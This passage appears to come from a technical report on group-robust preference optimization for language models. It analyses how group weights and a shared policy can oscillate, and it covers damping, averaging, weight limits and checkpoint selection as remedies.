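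| Group Robust Preference Optimization | Loss on the group's comparisons | The same, corrected for group size | Group-conditioned | Nothing, unless the developer mixes in fixed weights | Mostly extra training effort on its own answers |
| MaxMin-RLHF | Average reward | All weight to the lowest group | Shared | Another group becomes the lowest | Up to all the weight, by looking worst off |
| APPA | Average of recent rewards | Softmax that favors low averages | Shared | Older rewards fade, so a constant gap gives a constant weight | About 2.7 times the relative weight for scores 0.1 lower |
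| AutoMixAlign | Excess loss over a specialist model | Multiplicative weights plus a minimum weight | One model, but each task has its own prompts | Matching the specialist | Little, unless the specialist memorizes random answers |
| WAPA | Estimated error in a person's data | Buy the most valuable label next | Group-conditioned | Each label reduces the person's disadvantage | No extra labels, because selection comes before the answers |
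| Weighting by accuracy | Squared error against a later outcome | Multiply by one minus a multiple of the error | Shared | Other labelers prove equally accurate | Influence over one answer, for a small loss of later weight |
| Perpetual voting | Past wins | Lower the weight after a win | Shared decision | Winning | Later weight, by not backing an option that wins anyway |

The last-column entries for group DRO and AutoMixAlign are inferences from the update rules. Under group DRO, a group that answers at random on questions it doesn't care about keeps a high loss, so it gets extra weight, which also applies to the questions it does care about. AutoMixAlign subtracts its specialist's loss, which is also high on the random answers, and this removes most of the extra weight.

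### Cumulative and recent-average rules

Group DRO and GR-DPO add up a group's losses from the start of training, while APPA averages that group's recent rewards. If the gap between two groups stays at 0.1, the ratio of their weights changes very differently under the two approaches.

| Steps with a gap of 0.1 | Cumulative rule, step size 0.01 | Softmax over recent averages, temperature 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
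| 100 | 1.1 | 2.7 |
| 1,000 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| 5,000 | 148 | 2.7 |

If the gap reverses after 5,000 steps, so that the other group is now 0.1 behind, the cumulative rule takes another 5,000 steps to return to equal weights. Until then, it favors the better-served group. With APPA's settings, the recent average crosses zero within four steps.

Random noise is a bigger problem for the recent-average rule than for the cumulative rule, at least at these settings. If there is no real gap between the groups but the measured gap fluctuates from step to step with a standard deviation of 0.1, the recent-average rule typically gives one group about 1.4 times the other's weight. Under the cumulative rule, the errors largely cancel, though never completely, and the typical ratio is only 1.07 even after 5,000 steps. Chen and colleagues show that the accumulated noise behaves like a random walk, and that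 it drifts towards the noisier group when the size of the noise is proportional to the loss.

The recent-average rule also can't close every gap. It gives a group extra weight only while that group is behind, so a group that needs 2.7 times the other's weight to keep up will stay about 0.1 behind. A cumulative rule can close the gap completely because the extra weight remains after the gap has gone.

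Accumulation makes most sense when the signal measures something lasting. Hao and Duan's accuracy rule also accumulates errors, and a labeler's accuracy is probably fairly stable, so old results stay informative. But training is meant to change how badly a model serves a group, so an average of recent values suits that signal better.

### A model that swings between two answers

The extra weight that a group keeps under a cumulative rule can also make a model overshoot. The simplest case has two groups and a shared policy that answers A with probability $p$. Group 1 wants A and has a loss of $1-p$, and group 2 wants B and has a loss of $p$. The worst-group loss is lowest at $p=0.5$.

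Let $x$ be the logarithm of group 1's weight divided by group 2's. Multiplicative weights adds the difference between the losses, $1-2p$, to $x$ at every step, scaled by a step size $a$. The model takes gradient steps of size $b$ on the weighted loss $\alpha_1(1-p)+\alpha_2 p$, so $p$ rises in proportion to $\alpha_1-\alpha_2$, which equals $\tanh(x/2)$ because the weights sum to one. If the steps are small enough to treat time as continuous, the two rates of change are

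$$x'=a(1-2p),\qquad p'=b\tanh(x/2)$$

The weights stop changing when the losses are equal, and the model stops changing when the weights are equal. Neither settles unless both conditions hold at once. The table shows one cycle with $a=0.1$ and $b=0.01$, starting from equal weights and a model that answers A 70% of the time.

| Step | Probability of A | Weight of group 1 | Weight of group 2 | What happens next |
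|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.50 | Group 2 has the higher loss and gains weight |
| 52 | 0.50 | 0.21 | 0.79 | The losses are equal, but the weights still push the model towards B |
| 104 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.50 | Group 1 has the higher loss and gains weight |
| 157 | 0.50 | 0.79 | 0.21 | The weights still push the model towards A |
| 209 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.50 | The cycle repeats |

The model reaches the fair compromise at step 52 but overshoots it, because group 2's weight has grown to nearly four times group 1's.

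The cycle closes exactly because one quantity never changes:

$$E=a\left(p-\tfrac12\right)^2+2b\ln\cosh(x/2)$$

The rate of change of $E$ is $a(2p-1)\,p'+b\tanh(x/2)\,x'$. Substituting the two equations gives $ab(2p-1)\tanh(x/2)+ab(1-2p)\tanh(x/2)$, which is zero. $E$ is therefore constant, like the energy of a frictionless pendulum, so the swings neither grow nor shrink. For small swings, $\tanh(x/2)$ is close to $x/2$, and the two equations combine into $x''=-ab\,x$, the equation of a spring. Its period is $2\pi/\sqrt{ab}$, or about 199 steps here. Larger swings take slightly longer, which is why the cycle in the table lasts 209 steps.

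The cycle in the example is unusually persistent, partly because the groups want opposite things from one shared policy. GR-IPO's country experiment uses a group-conditioned policy, so it is a poor test for this kind of cycle.

Second, the losses are linear. With the logarithmic losses $-\log p$ and $-\log(1-p)$, which are closer to the DPO loss, the loss for one group rises steeply when the model moves too far towards the other. Small swings then shrink by half about every 35 steps at the same step sizes. Methods that weight rewards are less protected, since a group's expected reward is linear in the answer probabilities. The curvature has to come from the KL penalty, which adds little when $\beta$ is small.

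### How a pull towards equal weights damps the cycle

Friction makes a pendulum settle, and a pull of $x$ towards zero has the same effect on the weights:

$$x'=a(1-2p)-c\,x$$

For small swings, this gives $x''+c\,x'+ab\,x=0$, the equation for a spring with friction. The swings shrink in proportion to $e^{-ct/2}$. With $c=0.02$ and the same $a$ and $b$, they halve about every 69 steps, so they have mostly died out after two or three cycles.

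A softmax over recent averages has such a pull built in. If each group's reward is the probability that it gets the answer it wants, the rule used by Srewa and colleagues changes $x$ as follows:

$$x\;\leftarrow\;0.8\,x+\frac{0.2}{0.1}(1-2p)$$

This is the damped equation with $a=2$ and $c=0.2$. The weights respond 20 times as strongly to a gap as in the cycle above, but with $b=0.01$ the swings halve every seven steps. Fading old rewards therefore prevents both unlimited growth and lasting cycles. The calculation assumes the server takes a weighted average of the rewards, and it leaves out APPA's own formula for combining them and its fairness threshold.

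### Averages converge while the last step may not

The example is a version of Matching Pennies, a game in which one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. It is zero-sum, meaning one player's gain is the other's loss. In *Cycles in Adversarial Regularized Learning*, Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017) proved that if the equilibrium of a zero-sum game requires both players to play every option with positive probability, almost every path in continuous time keeps returning arbitrarily close to its starting point. This holds for a broad family of learning rules, and each player may use a different one, as the weights and the model do here.

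The average over time still converges. Adding up $x'=a(1-2p)$ from equal weights over $T$ steps gives

$$\text{average of } p=\frac12-\frac{x_T}{2aT}$$

In the cycle above, $x$ never moves further than 1.31 from zero, so after 1,000 steps the average of $p$ is within 0.007 of one half, although $p$ still swings between 0.3 and 0.7. Mertikopoulos and colleagues point out that the usual guarantees concern such averages, so we can't use them to tell whether a process settles or cycles forever.

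Real training happens in discrete steps, and their order affects whether swings grow. In simultaneous updates, the weights and the model each respond to the other's previous state. In the example, this lag makes small swings grow by about 10% per cycle, so they double in about seven cycles. In alternating updates, the weights move first and the model responds to the new weights, which keeps small swings the same size.

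Published results show the same contrast:

- Bailey and Piliouras (2018), in *Multiplicative Weights Update in Zero-Sum Games*, proved that simultaneous multiplicative weights moves away from an equilibrium that mixes all options and towards the boundary, where some options have no weight. Even decreasing step sizes don't prevent this.
- With random noise, according to *Stochastic Multiplicative Weights Updates in Zero-Sum Games* (2021), play concentrates around all-or-nothing strategies. For preference groups, that would mean nearly all the weight on one group at a time.
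- For plain gradient steps in games without limits on the strategies, Bailey, Gidel and Piliouras (2019), in *Finite Regret and Cycles with Fixed Step-Size via Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent*, found that simultaneous updates diverge, while alternating ones stay bounded and cycle.
- *On the Convergence of Alternating Regret Matching Algorithms* (2026) gives a game based on rock-paper-scissors in which one learning rule stays away from equilibrium under simultaneous updates, although the same rule converges under alternating ones.

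Alternation also makes the averages converge faster. After $T$ steps, the standard error bound for simultaneous updates shrinks as $T^{-1/2}$. *Alternating Mirror Descent for Constrained Min-Max Games* (Wibisono, Tao and Piliouras, 2022) proves a rate of $T^{-2/3}$ for a family of alternating rules that includes multiplicative weights. *Logarithmic Regret for Alternating Mirror Descent* (Nan and Kroer, 2026) improves this to $(\log T)/T$, with a step size set in advance from the length of the run. At 10,000 steps and ignoring constants, the three rates are 0.01, 0.002 and 0.0009.

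None of these rates applies to the last step. *AltGDA Achieves Global O(1/T) Ergodic Convergence in Matrix Games* (Nan, Kroer and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that matches the case above, except that the losses are scaled differently and both players take plain gradient steps. One player starts with a 75 to 25 mix and the other with an even one. The duality gap is the total the two players could gain if each switched to its best reply. It is zero at the equilibrium and at most 2 in this game. With any step size up to 0.5, the gap of the current strategies never falls below 0.5. With a step size of 0.1, the gap of the averaged strategies is at most 0.0125 after 1,000 steps.

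The algorithms of Sagawa and colleagues and of Ramesh and colleagues both alternate their updates, because each model step uses the weights just computed. APPA's updates are closer to simultaneous, because its weights lag one step behind the model. In the example, the pull towards equal weights easily offsets this disadvantage, since any $c$ above $ab$ stops small swings from growing.

### Why the release date could decide the answer

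A developer normally releases a single checkpoint, which is a copy of the model saved at one moment in training, often the last. The convergence proofs for group DRO and GR-DPO don't apply to that checkpoint because they cover only averaged parameters.

In the example, a developer who stops training after five full cycles, at about step 1,044, gets a model that answers A 70% of the time. Stopping 104 steps later gives a model that answers A 30% of the time. Both runs used the same data, rule and definition of fairness, and had nearly the same average behavior. Nothing about the groups explains why Group 1's loss is 0.3 in one model and 0.7 in the other.

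The training records could also look reassuring, because the two groups have almost equal losses and almost equal weights when averaged over the run. A plot of each group's loss over time would show the cycle if the developer measured the losses several times per cycle.

### What the remedies cost

The easiest change is to take smaller steps. Dividing both step sizes by ten makes the cycle ten times as long and cuts the growth under simultaneous updates from 10% to 1% per cycle, but the answer still swings from 0.7 to 0.3 and back. Reducing only the weights' step size, from 0.1 to 0.01, keeps the weights between 0.40 and 0.60 but doesn't narrow the answer's swings either. Smaller steps also slow useful corrections, and a run that ends within the first quarter of a cycle never reaches the compromise.

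Averaging has the strongest theoretical support, but it is awkward for neural networks. Perolat, Munos and colleagues (2020) note in *From Poincaré Recurrence to Convergence in Imperfect Information Games* that deep networks are inherently difficult to average over time. Averaging two networks' parameters may not average their answers. A developer could instead keep many checkpoints and answer each prompt with one chosen at random. This reproduces the average behavior exactly, but storing and serving the checkpoints is expensive.

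Another option is to average the weights and keep them fixed at those averages in a second training run. This can fail when preferences conflict directly. In the example, the average weights are equal, so the total loss is 0.5 whatever the model answers, and training does not push the model towards the compromise. AutoMixAlign reports mixed results with averaged weights, which suggests that this option is worth testing in each case.

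Floors and caps on the weights reduce the swings but don't end them. If neither group's weight may fall below 0.3, the answer in the example soon swings only between 0.37 and 0.63. This works only if the limit applies to the stored weights. AutoMixAlign adds its minimum after the multiplicative update, so the stored weights can keep moving apart. In the example, a minimum of that kind wouldn't narrow the swings.

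A limit can also rule out the weights needed for a fair result. Suppose group 2 minds answer A only half as much, so that its loss is $p/2$. The worst-group loss is then lowest at $p=2/3$, where both groups have a loss of 0.33. Keeping the model there requires a weight of one third for group 1 and two thirds for group 2. With a floor of 0.4 for each group, group 2's weight can't exceed 0.6, so the model ends up always answering A and group 2's loss rises to 0.5.

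Adding limits on the signal helps when measurements are unreliable. Chen and colleagues tested this by corrupting the signal from the code teacher partway through a run, which raised the measured loss to about 2.5 times its normal level. Their scheduler, RDS-MOPD, changed code's share of the prompts by only about one percentage point on average, whereas D³-MOPD cut that share to 18% and gave almost all of the difference to math. The limits also cause a short delay, because a real jump in the loss takes about three steps to register fully. The comparison used one run of each method.

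A penalty for moving away from the starting weights adds a pull that damps the cycle, but it also shifts the point where training settles. In the example with the milder group 2, $a=0.1$ and a pull of $c=0.02$ give $p=0.76$ instead of 0.67, with a loss of 0.24 for group 1 and 0.38 for group 2. The losses stay unequal because the penalty keeps pulling the weights back toward equality, and only a lasting gap in the losses can hold them at the unequal values where training settles.

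Perolat and colleagues found the same trade-off in games and proposed a correction. They train under a penalty until training settles, make the result the new reference point, and repeat. In this example, one repetition is enough to bring the model to 0.67, because the first run already reaches the right weights. A language model would probably need several repetitions, and each adds training time.

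A more specialized remedy is an optimistic update, which uses recent changes in the signal to anticipate the next one. *Last-Iterate Convergence* (Daskalakis and Panageas, 2018) proved that the last step converges under an optimistic version of multiplicative weights, but this can take a very long time. *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence of Learning in Games Requires Forgetful Algorithms* (Cai, Farina and colleagues, 2024) constructed games with two options per player in which the last step is still far from equilibrium after $1/\delta$ rounds, where $\delta$ can be as small as one likes. In these games, the equilibrium gives one option almost no weight. The rule builds up so much evidence for the other option that it overshoots and needs many rounds to undo it. Cai and colleagues conclude that fast convergence of the last step generally requires a rule that discards old evidence quickly.

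A developer who measures each group's loss on comparisons held out of training can choose the checkpoint with the lowest worst-group loss instead of taking the last one. In the example, the model passes through the compromise twice per cycle, and with a checkpoint every ten steps, one of them would be within about 0.03 of it. The drawback is mainly for small groups, which must give up scarce training data for the test. GR-IPO's country experiment had about 31 test questions for China, so at an accuracy near 75%, the standard error is about eight percentage points. With so few questions, the best score among many checkpoints is partly luck, so the developer needs a further set of unused questions to measure how well the chosen model serves the group.
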